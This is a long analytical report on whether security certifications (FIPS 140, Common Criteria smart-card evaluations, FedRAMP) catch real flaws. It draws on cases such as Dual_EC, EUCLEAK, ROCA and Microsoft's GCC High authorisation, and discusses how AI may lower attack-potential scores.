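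Cryptographers had therefore known of the danger for years when *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) studied how much computation an attack on ordinary encrypted web connections would take. In 2013, The New York Times and ProPublica had reported, drawing on documents from Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency subverted the standard. Nobody has published the original document that names Dual_EC, and Cohney and colleagues write that the allegation cannot be verified empirically.

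The danger was real, regardless of who chose NIST's constants. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had inserted malicious constants into the software on its ScreenOS VPN devices, which probably allowed the intruder to decrypt customers' traffic. NIST removed Dual_EC from its standard in June 2015.

More diligent testing would not have helped, because only the party that generated the constants can tell whether they hide a backdoor. The people who write the requirements must guard against this kind of flaw, either by choosing constants in a way that outsiders can check or by dropping the algorithm when credible warnings arrive. A mistake in an approved list can also affect everyone who must choose from it. The damage here was limited because vendors could choose other approved generators. Cohney and colleagues knew of only two significant products that used Dual_EC, Juniper's ScreenOS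 and a software library from RSA.

### Patches and the queue

When someone finds a flaw in a validated module, the vendor has to fix it and then get the fix validated. Until then, federal agencies have to treat the patched module as providing no protection, but they can keep using the flawed one unless NIST revokes its validation.

*Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (Deboyser, 2018) reports that FIPS 140 had no dedicated process for vulnerabilities until 2018. Deboyser, a certification engineer at Thales, led a group of vendors, laboratories and officials that designed a shorter process, which NIST adopted in May of that year. The laboratory tests a limited set of requirements, and the vendor pays no certification fee. The update is allowed to fix only the published CVE, and if it changes an algorithm's code, the vendor must repeat the algorithm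 tests.

Cohney and colleagues suggest that the cost of recertifying products may help keep obsolete cryptography in use. NIST issued the first validations for X9.31's replacements in 2008, yet 47% of the generator certificates it issued between then and 2016 were for X9.31. This fits their suggestion but doesn't prove it, because vendors also keep old algorithms so that new devices can communicate with old ones, and many devices stay in service for a long time.

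The queue for validation adds to the delay. Celi and colleagues write that testing and validation could take up to two years, while software makers release new versions every few weeks or months. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* records that the government approved a new standard, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. In September 2020, just before laboratories began testing under it, NIST acknowledged a "significant backlog". The first certificates, for four Apple modules, were not issued until December 2022, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022).

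In June 2024 NIST began issuing interim validations, which last two years instead of five. The testing laboratory atsec wrote in *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024) that the reviews were less rigorous and gave less assurance. NIST stopped taking interim submissions in December 2024. Some modules continued to face long waits. According to sec-certs, an Amazon module that joined the queue in May 2025 waited 329 days for its review to begin.

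The government's part of the queue has since become much shorter. FedRAMP counted 285 modules in review in July 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) showed 217 on 10 August, and NIST listed 181 on 30 November. NIST's list showed 13 of those waiting for a reviewer. Nine had been waiting less than five weeks, including a module for Palo Alto Networks' firewalls. The other four dated from 2025 and came from two Korean-owned drive makers.

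The number of modules at laboratories has barely changed, from 234 in July to 226 in late November. NIST has listed one of them, a Microsoft library for the 2023 version of Windows 11, since April 2025. A listing shows only that the vendor has a contract and has delivered the module and its documents, so a long stay on the list may not mean the laboratory is slow.

### FIPS 140-3 and automated testing

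Under NIST's timetable, the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations moved to the historical list after 21 September 2026. FedRAMP gave cloud providers whose replacement modules might not be ready three options: move to a validated FIPS 140-3 module, stay on the old one, or switch early to a new module that is still awaiting validation. Providers that choose either of the last two must record it as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP told them it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here." That response is unhelpful but honest, because a provider can't use a missing validation to judge which of the two modules is safer.

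NIST is addressing the delays mainly through automation. Celi and colleagues describe a system that NIST was introducing during 2026. The laboratory submits its evidence in a structured form, and software determines which requirements apply to the module and immediately alerts the laboratory if anything is missing. A person still reviews the submission, partly to catch mistakes such as registering a network switch as software.

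This should save reviewers from chasing incomplete paperwork, but for some requirements the software checks only that the submission refers to the relevant entry in the security policy. A vendor that entered "hard-coded" as the source of a generator's key could pass such a check. The same structured data would make it easy to search every submission for fixed keys, but NIST would first have to decide that a fixed key is a reason to fail a submission.

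Automation would have helped even less with the IBM 4758, because the evaluators had no reason to look at the banking software, or with Dual_EC, because it was on the approved list. Automation may eventually speed up patching, but the first version handles only complete submissions for new modules, and NIST has left fixes for published CVEs to a later phase.

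## Do evaluations that include real attacks find the flaws?

FIPS 140 testing still leaves out attacks that measure a chip's power use or emissions, but laboratories carry them out in Common Criteria evaluations of smart-card chips. These chips, also called secure elements, hold the keys in bank cards, passports, computers and login tokens, and must protect those keys even from a thief with the equipment to attack the chip. They get the strictest evaluations of any commercial security product, so if attacking a product finds more flaws than checking its documents and functions does, the difference should be visible here.

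### How laboratories score an attack

At AVA_VAN grades 1 and 2, a product must resist an attacker with "Basic" attack potential. Grades 3, 4 and 5 require resistance to "Enhanced-Basic", "Moderate" and "High" potential, respectively. Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements, has its chips evaluated at grade 4 or 5, while the PAN-OS firewall is evaluated at grade 1.

Attack potential is a points score for the effort an attack takes. When evaluators find a possible way in, they add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the product, and equipment an attacker would need. As IPA explains in its guide to the method, a product can pass with a known flaw if exploiting the flaw would take more points than the grade requires. Even the highest grade is therefore based on the lowest-scoring attack the evaluators found, and doesn't mean that the product has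 no flaws.

Smart cards have their own tables for scoring attacks, set out in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Each attack gets two scores, one for devising it and one for repeating it on another card, because the first attacker may publish instructions that make it much easier for everyone else.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of an attacker who extracts an encryption key through statistical analysis of measurements. The points match ENISA's current tables:

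| Factor | Devising the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points. A card must resist every attack that scores below 25 to pass at AVA_VAN.4, and every attack below 31 to pass at AVA_VAN.5, so this card would pass at AVA_VAN.4 but fail at AVA_VAN.5. Six of the points are for "critical" knowledge, design information that the developer restricts to a few of its own staff. If an attacker didn't need this knowledge, the score would fall to 20 and the card would resist only a Basic attacker.

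The scores depend partly on judgement. Evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack instead of carrying it out in full, and the developer can challenge their figures. If the evaluators and developer cannot agree, the certification body decides. ENISA expects testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 to take about three person-months.

### The flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

In *EUCLEAK*, Thomas Roche (2024) of NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure elements, described a flaw in the cryptographic library that Infineon supplies with its chips. When a chip produced a certain kind of digital signature, the duration of one calculation depended on a secret number. Roche learned enough about this timing from the chip's electromagnetic emissions to recover the private key.

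Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small token for logging in to websites. An attacker would need the token for a few minutes, then about a day of computing, to make a working copy. The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years, during which the chips and the library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

For most users the danger is small. The attacker has to get the token, open its case, and then repair and return it to avoid suspicion. The work takes custom software, technical skill and equipment that SC Media priced at about $11,000. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the flaw has a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, and the attacker may also need the victim's password or PIN. Roche advises people to keep using their tokens, because the tokens protect against phishing, which is far more common. Roche had not checked whether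 the attack works on passports or other products with Infineon chips.

The figure of 80 also makes the failure look worse than it was. Roche (2025), in a talk also titled *EUCLEAK*, counted 77 certification reports for 18 chips, so many of the evaluations were repeats. A laboratory re-evaluating a chip may have had little reason to recheck code that had already passed. Evaluators of a card built on a certified chip normally accept the chip's results. Because these evaluations are not really independent, a flaw missed in an early one can go unnoticed in many later ones.

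But AVA_VAN.5 is meant to cover attackers with physical access, skill and equipment, so the need for these does not excuse the laboratories. Roche's attack scores roughly 24 points on ENISA's tables. Devising it accounts for 15, because it took more than a month and required an expert, specialised equipment and a similar card to experiment on. Repeating it accounts for the other 9, because a proficient person with specialised equipment would need about a day. Official evaluators might score it differently, but choosing the harder option wherever the scoring is doubtful raises the total only to about 30. At either score, the chip should have failed at AVA_VAN.5 if a laboratory had found the flaw.

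The laboratories may have missed it partly because nobody had published an attack of this kind on the algorithm. Roche quotes an earlier paper's judgement that the algorithm was safe in this respect because no such attack was known. Laboratories have to consider a catalogue of known types of attack, and although ENISA encourages them to look for new ones, they have limited time. NinjaLab's project took two years, with long breaks. Its first attempt at a full attack failed in 2023, and the company dropped the project that summer, then resumed it in early 2024. A laboratory with three months could easily have stopped at the same point.

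Lack of time only partly excuses the laboratories, though, because evaluators at these grades can read the source code. Roche could not, and spent the longest part of the project working out from measurements what the code did, a step the laboratories could have skipped.

### Finding out which products share a flaw

In 2017 researchers had already disclosed a more serious flaw in Infineon's library, called ROCA. The library generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and signing, in a pattern that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one for common key lengths. Unlike EUCLEAK, the attack required no access to the card.

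Estonia's identity cards used the library, and Estonians could vote online with them. Governments and other large users were supposed to hear of the problem before the public did. On 20 June 2017 a memo from an affected Austrian health-care provider went to all EU member states. It named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned of the vulnerability only in early September, shortly before municipal elections.

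In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tested whether public certification records could have filled the gap. Starting from the two products in the memo, they followed references between certificates to two Infineon chips, and from those chips to more than 100 other certificates. The Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same library. To find it, somebody had to realise that the products shared the library, and then search for every chip that contained that version of it.

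The public CVE entry gave the library's version but covered only TPMs, which are security chips for computers, and mostly listed laptops. It omitted smart cards, although most of Infineon's also had the flaw. Searching the Common Criteria website for the version number turned up 32 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues' software linked 16 certificates to the CVE and found 119 more that referred to those. The researchers acknowledge that such a search is easier in hindsight. Even so, if each certificate had come with a list of software components, Estonian officials could have checked their own card as soon as they knew which library was at fault.

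Shared components also cause trouble when a vendor combines sound parts badly. In the Minerva case, a certified smart card leaked information about its keys through timing. The card relied on a certified cryptographic toolbox with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast, and the toolbox's security target made clear that the fast set had no protection against certain measurements. The card's developers had probably used the fast set by mistake. The toolbox's evaluators had described it correctly, and the card's evaluators were responsible for noticing how the developers were using it.

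### Recertification after EUCLEAK

On 19 April 2024, Roche told Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey) and the French and German authorities about EUCLEAK. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's library with its own, and released the new version on 6 May. Infineon had a working patch by late July, but as far as NinjaLab knew, it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when Roche published the flaw in September.

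Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which had certified many of the chips, then issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software. The products met the security criteria only with the update, according to heise online's article *EUCLEAK*. The BSI was still analysing other products that used Infineon's library, but had said German identity cards were not vulnerable. By March 2025, Roche had listed new versions of the library for three of Infineon's four chip families and for its TPMs. The oldest family, which includes the chip in the vulnerable YubiKeys, had no new version.

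A new certificate helps people who buy chips later, but it does not repair tokens people already own. The BSI told heise online that customers might have to manage the risk of some products instead of updating them. It relies on manufacturers to tell their own customers, who may sell to other companies. The same kind of chain failed in Estonia's case, although the BSI also shared information with other certification authorities.

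### Does attack testing work?

One can read EUCLEAK as evidence that the method fails. Laboratories had the source code, the equipment and 14 years of opportunities, but they missed a flaw that the highest grade should have ruled out. ROCA is stronger evidence, because the attacker did not need the card. Researchers have also used other attacks to extract keys from certified chips, including a chip from the Dutch manufacturer NXP that Google used in its Titan login token.

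On the other reading, attack testing removes most of the flaws that are easy to find or exploit and leaves mainly the hard ones. The attack on the Titan token took about ten hours with the device, and EUCLEAK took an expert two years of intermittent work. By contrast, the validated USB drives were broken with an altered program, and vendors had described their fixed keys in public documents. This is the pattern to expect if evaluators who attack products catch more flaws than evaluators who review paperwork.

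However, the same pattern could have other causes. Secure elements do little beyond storing keys, signing data and answering a short list of commands, so they offer fewer places for a mistake than a firewall does. Few people have the skill and equipment to attack them, so simple flaws may exist that nobody has looked for. Public records of their flaws are also sparse. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the CVE data for all certified smart cards, which they attribute partly to the industry reporting flaws elsewhere. They had to leave smart cards out when they compared assurance levels with the severity of flaws.

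Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the two readings:

- **Laboratories' own records.** These would show how many exploitable flaws evaluators found and developers fixed before certification. If the number is large, the method is doing much more good than the published failures suggest.
- **Planted flaws.** A certification body could give laboratories chips with deliberate flaws of known difficulty, without telling them which chips have any. The share they caught below 31 points would measure how reliable an AVA_VAN.5 pass is.
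- **Scores for flaws found later.** If most flaws in certified chips score above the threshold, the laboratories are doing what they promise. If most score below it, they are missing attacks that they should find.
- **A fair comparison.** Independent researchers could spend the same time and money attacking similar certified and uncertified chips.

The planted flaws would be the most informative, because the tester would know which ones the laboratories had missed. Until somebody runs such a trial, the second reading seems more likely to be right about flaws that are easy to exploit, since evaluators who try known attacks on a chip should catch the obvious failures. But EUCLEAK and ROCA are good reasons not to treat a pass at AVA_VAN.5 as proof that no attack below 31 points exists.

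### How AI changes the score

An attack's score can fall without any change to the product. IPA warns evaluators that faster hardware or a new tool can make an old attack easier. Publishing an attack has a similar effect. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced EUCLEAK in two weeks, partly with equipment it made itself.

AI could lower scores for many products at once by reducing the time and expertise that attacks require. Two of IPA's examples, which use the general Common Criteria tables, show how much this can change the result. In one, an expert needs up to two weeks to adapt an attack tool from the internet. That attack scores 12 points, so a product with the flaw passes at EAL1 to EAL3 and fails at EAL4. In the other, a proficient attacker downloads a working tool and succeeds within a day. That attack scores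 3 points, so the product fails at every level. If an AI model could adapt the tool on request, the first attack would become as easy as the second.

The effect on Thiebeauld's smart card would be smaller but still important. If AI allowed a proficient person to devise the attack in under a week, instead of an expert in under a month, the score would drop from 26 to 22 and the card would no longer pass at AVA_VAN.4. If AI could also work out the design without the developer's confidential documents, the score would drop to 16.

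AI has already replaced scarce expertise in one case in cryptography. HAWK, a candidate in NIST's competition for digital signatures that can withstand quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Using the model cost about $100,000.

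The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew it. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) argues that this shows the evaluation process working, which is fair in that the flaw was found before anyone had deployed HAWK. But two rounds of specialist review had missed it, and without the model HAWK might have advanced further.

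HAWK is a mathematical design, not a finished product, and no evaluation laboratory had assessed it, so the case does not show how quickly AI could break a certified chip. It is also a single success that the model's developer chose to publish. CryptanalysisBench, a broader test of 191 code-breaking tasks, gives some idea of how general the ability is. Five AI models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 full-strength schemes in a harder group (The Hacker News, 2026).

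ENISA's tables have no separate factor for AI. Evaluators would have to record its help as less time or lower expertise, and perhaps count the fees for using the model as equipment, since ENISA includes online services there. Devising an attack adds 10 points if it takes an expert more than a month, but 4 if it takes a proficient person less than a week. Even if the AI service counted as specialised equipment, it would add only 3 points, 2 more than an ordinary computer, so an attack like the one on HAWK would still score lower with AI's help.

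Laboratories can use the same models and, unlike outsiders, can give them the source code and design documents. Checking the results may become the main constraint. Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it. In a second project, the model improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher, but the attack was far too demanding to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Chip laboratories should more often get results that are easy to check, because they can test whether an attack extracts a known key from a sample.

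Even with AI, the need for physical access would limit attacks on smart cards. AI might have saved Roche much of the two years spent reconstructing Infineon's code, but somebody would still have had to take a YubiKey from its owner and measure it. For a product that attackers can reach over the internet, such as a firewall, the score depends much more on time, expertise and knowledge of the design. AI is most likely to reduce how much of these an attacker needs, and a certificate issued before a new model comes out includes no score for attackers who use that model.

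## How was a cloud service approved that its reviewers could not assess?

Laboratories that evaluate smart-card chips can read the source code and attack the finished product, but FedRAMP's reviewers depend much more on what a cloud provider tells them. On 26 December 2024, FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a suite of Microsoft office services for sensitive government data, although its reviewers had written that they could not judge how secure it was. ProPublica reconstructed the case in March 2026 from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of whom spoke anonymously. Microsoft disputes parts of their account.

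### Nearly five years of review

The small FedRAMP office could not keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed cloud services themselves and left FedRAMP to do a final check. The Justice Department reviewed GCC High this way, after an assessor hired by Microsoft had examined it. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved the service and soon deployed it across the department. Her decision also put it on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", which amounted to free advertising.

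FedRAMP began its own review that April, though in theory it had little left to do, because everyone had applied the same requirements. Around that time the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP began to examine new applications more closely.

The reviewers noticed that Microsoft had not supplied data-flow diagrams, which show how data travels between servers and where the provider encrypts it. A general statement that a service uses encryption is not enough, because data may be readable wherever a server decrypts it to pass it on. Microsoft objected that diagramming every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked for just the diagram for Exchange Online, its email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that omitted where data is encrypted and decrypted.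 Similar exchanges went on for years, and a former reviewer told ProPublica that the team "never got past Exchange".

Microsoft blames FedRAMP for this. John Bergin, the company's main contact with the programme, said that Microsoft's drawings always lacked something because there was no standard for them. The complaint has some merit, since two reviewers could reasonably want different amounts of detail. FedRAMP has since promised assessors "no more ghost rules", meaning that demands must rest on written requirements. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template showing the detail it wanted, and former team members said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's engineers had struggled to map its products, which contain decades-old code. If they are right, a written standard would not have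 solved the problem.

Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, also had doubts. According to a former reviewer, both firms privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that it was difficult or impossible to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged such confidential warnings because it knew that assessors might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams that FedRAMP required. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, says assessors should record such problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them. The private warnings helped FedRAMP, but an agency that relied on the official assessment would not have known about them.

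In mid-2023, Chinese hackers stole officials' email from GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorised. After a call with the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, believed he had its support to stand firm. That October he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again. His staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review, or about 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. ENISA expects laboratories to spend roughly as long testing a single smart-card chip at the highest grade.

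Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the department, and Rogers supported him. He reasoned that FedRAMP approves the assessment firms, so it should raise any doubts about their work with them. FedRAMP did put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disagreed with. But improving an assessor's future work does not provide the evidence missing from an earlier assessment.

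A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the dispute over diagrams and tried to examine other evidence. The team got through only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". This weakens Microsoft's defence, because a team that was not asking for diagrams reached much the same conclusion.

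FedRAMP nevertheless authorised the service, with conditions for continued oversight. It attached a report that listed the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks. Microsoft says that it never received the team's criticisms, that it provided comprehensive documentation throughout, and that it has met the conditions.

### Why refusal became harder each year

FedRAMP let agencies deploy GCC High while it was still reviewing the service. In April 2020, a refusal would have mainly affected the Justice Department. By late 2024, other agencies and defence contractors were using it too. The contractors' cloud services had to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft had marketed GCC High to them as meeting those standards. The reviewers wrote that a refusal would affect multiple agencies, and judged a conditional authorisation to be "better value".

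More users also mean more harm if a service is insecure, so the case for refusal should have grown as well. But refusal is certain to disrupt agencies immediately, while a break-in may never happen. Reviewers who cannot see inside a service also cannot reliably estimate the risk of a break-in, so they have little to weigh against the known disruption of moving several agencies to another product.

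Early deployment also reduced the pressure on Microsoft to answer questions, since it could sell the service without an authorisation. Microsoft still faced some pressure, because customers were asking about the delay and it feared that starting again would signal a problem. FedRAMP could have used that pressure in 2020 by setting a deadline for the diagrams and rejecting the application if Microsoft missed it.

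Banning all use before approval could have left the Justice Department's data less safe, since its officials regarded the cloud as an improvement on the old government data centres. A better compromise might have been to let the department continue but stop other agencies from joining until Microsoft answered the main questions. Refusing approval would then at least not have disrupted more agencies as time went on.

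The same thing could happen with AI. In 2025 the US government arranged for agencies to buy AI tools at very low prices, including ChatGPT for $1 and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. In a later article on the lessons for AI, ProPublica warns that cheap offers can lock customers in. If agencies come to depend on a tool before anyone has assessed it properly, they will give it up only if a later assessment is very damning.

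### Two views of FedRAMP's job

In 2024 a White House memorandum described FedRAMP as an expert programme that must be able to analyse and validate providers' security claims. The GSA now takes a narrower view, telling ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to ensure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves.

The GSA's view is reasonable because agencies hold different data and face different threats, so a service may suit one agency and not another. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and under this approach each may have to repeat work that FedRAMP was set up to do once. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the memorandum, said that after a security failure the public would not expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher".

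The authorisation of GCC High is hard to defend on either view. FedRAMP's team wrote that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions", and the GSA says FedRAMP exists to support such decisions. The warning attached to the authorisation was useful, but agencies still did not have the missing information.

Justice officials learned of one such gap from ProPublica's reporting in 2025. Microsoft had used engineers based in China to help maintain cloud systems, including GCC High, although the department barred non-US citizens from such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but says it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

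A May 2026 preview of FedRAMP's rules, *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), also tells agencies not to ask providers for extra information about vulnerabilities unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need. This spares providers from answering the same questions many times, but it fits badly with the idea that agencies, not FedRAMP, should judge whether a service is secure enough.

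### The theft of officials' email

ProPublica did not report a break-in at GCC High. The theft from GCC shows more directly that an authorised provider can still leave customers exposed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

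They had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with such a key, and the email service accepts the token as proof of who the user is. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert to warn staff about old keys still in use. A second mistake let the consumer key open business and government mailboxes too. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

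The State Department detected the intrusion with a custom alert based on a log of mailbox access. It had that log only because it paid for a premium licence, so customers with cheaper licences could not have set up the same alert.

The Board put most of the blame on Microsoft's security culture and noted that other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. It also found that the government's compliance requirements did not consistently require providers to manage keys and issue tokens soundly, so a provider could pass an assessment without those safeguards. The weakness was also harder to find because Microsoft had two separate identity systems. It replaced keys automatically in its enterprise system, so an assessor who looked only there would have seen good practice. As with the IBM 4758, the weakness was in a part next to the one an evaluator would naturally examine.

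The diagrams that FedRAMP wanted for GCC High might not have exposed a flaw like this, because they were about the encryption of data in transit, not the keys that prove who a user is. The Board made broader recommendations, asking FedRAMP to re-examine older authorisations periodically, convene government experts for special reviews in the most serious cases, and require providers to give customers access logs at no extra cost.

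### When the evidence may be false

Reviewers of GCC High knew that information was missing, but false information is harder to catch. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025), prosecutors allege that a manager misled federal customers about a cloud platform between 2020 and 2021. She allegedly claimed that required safeguards were in place despite repeated warnings that they were not, and told others to hide the system's true state from assessors during tests and demonstrations. ProPublica identifies her as a former Accenture employee. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

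If the allegations are true, the assessors saw a staged demonstration. They could have guarded against this by choosing which parts of the system to inspect and querying those parts themselves instead of relying on the provider's staff.

Private companies face a similar problem when they request SOC 2 reports from suppliers. In these reports, an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, such as how it grants employees access to data. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The supplier describes its own system and controls, and the auditor tests them against general criteria. A clean report is therefore evidence that the supplier followed certain practices, but it isn't evidence that an attacker would fail to break in.

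In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without proper checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may themselves be liable. An anonymous accusation does not establish that Delve did this or that such fraud is common. But it describes a risk that any automated scheme has to address, because software can fill in a report whether or not anyone has checked the facts.

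### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has committed heavily to automation. Under its older process, Rev5, a provider's security plan often runs to more than 800 pages, and much of it can be out of date before the next annual assessment. In March 2025 the programme launched 20x, in which providers use software to collect evidence continuously. They have to satisfy Key Security Indicators, which are outcomes that a secure service should achieve, instead of the long catalogue of controls. The provider chooses how to measure each indicator.

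FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) uses a firewall to illustrate the evidence FedRAMP wants. The provider first shows that the rules for blocking traffic are in place, preferably by letting the assessor see how it deploys them. It then shows that the firewall actually blocks traffic, for instance with figures on what it has stopped. Assessors must examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, not just documents or screenshots. This should make it harder to stage a demonstration, if the assessor has enough access and skill.

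The automated checks can also be wrong. FedRAMP warns assessors that "automation is not proof by itself", since a dashboard can show green while the software behind it misses some accounts or equipment. It tells them to trace important results back to the original data and to find out what would have counted as a failure. Somebody still has to understand the service, which the reviewers of GCC High could not do.

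A provider can now apply without an agency sponsor, so FedRAMP can review a service before any agency depends on it, when a refusal would disrupt nobody. If this option had existed in 2020, FedRAMP might have been able to reject GCC High.

The first results are mostly about demand and speed. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions in 2025, 13 of which the programme finished reviewing during that phase. FedRAMP (2026) reported 14 qualifying submissions for the second phase. It granted that phase's first pilot authorisations on 6 March 2026, and six more providers had received one by 27 April. Assessors liked the collaboration but were unsure how deeply they were expected to test. The pilots covered low and moderate levels of risk, and compliance-management tools were the largest group in the first phase. These results do not show that the method would work for a sprawling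 older suite such as GCC High.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot and that the programme would take no new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. Existing Rev5 authorisations end on 31 December 2028, according to *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Providers of older services must move to the new process by then, and FedRAMP may again have to decide whether to refuse a product that much of the government uses.

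### Does 20x measure exploitability?

Key Security Indicators address exploitability only indirectly. They can show that a provider reviews its training or blocks unwanted traffic, but not whether an attacker could get in by another route. FedRAMP deals with exploitability in a separate set of rules, which apply to both 20x and Rev5 services. It brought them forward after a June 2026 directive from the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, on fixing the most dangerous flaws first. FedRAMP (2026) said then that the monthly scans most Rev5 providers relied on were insufficient. The new rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and providers that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

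FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires a provider to judge whether each flaw it detects is likely to be exploitable in its own service. The provider must also judge whether data from the internet could trigger the flaw, even on a server with no direct internet connection, and how badly exploitation would affect agencies. It must assume that attackers can automate the attack unless it has evidence to the contrary. These judgments are much closer to what buyers need to know than a scanner's count of flaws, many of which pose no real danger in the service as deployed.

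But the provider makes these judgements itself, and FedRAMP recommends no particular method. A provider that rates a flaw as unlikely to be exploitable may avoid urgent work. FedRAMP responds that careless providers are more likely to suffer a break-in, and that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against their certification. The first deterrent works only after customers have been exposed.

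Attack testing by outsiders could provide an earlier check. For most Rev5 services, FedRAMP's assessment rules require assessors to cover certain controls every year, including independent penetration testing and red-team exercises, in which testers imitate real attackers. For 20x, the same rules require a yearly assessment of all the Key Security Indicators but don't name those tests. Assessors may still carry them out, but the uncertainty about depth in the pilot suggests that practice could vary a lot.

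The new reports could eventually help to measure how well providers judge flaws. Providers must report how they rated each flaw and what finally happened to it. FedRAMP could compare those ratings with later break-ins, and have independent testers try to exploit a random sample of the flaws that providers had dismissed. If the testers often succeeded, agencies would know not to trust the ratings, ideally before attackers exploited such flaws.

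## Do certified products have fewer or milder vulnerabilities?

Failures such as ROCA and EUCLEAK show that certified products can have serious flaws, but so can uncertified ones. Buyers need to know whether certified products have fewer or milder flaws on average than uncertified ones. Few researchers have tried to measure this. In the largest attempt, Janovsky and colleagues used their sec-certs software to compare the public record of Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities.

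### Matching certificates to vulnerabilities

The database links each CVE to standard records of the products it affects. The software searched for a product record that resembled the certificate's title and had the same vendor and main version number. It then assigned the certificate every CVE listed for that product. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

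| | Active certificates | Archived certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,631 | 3,725 |
| With at least one known vulnerability | 88 (5%) | 274 (7%) |

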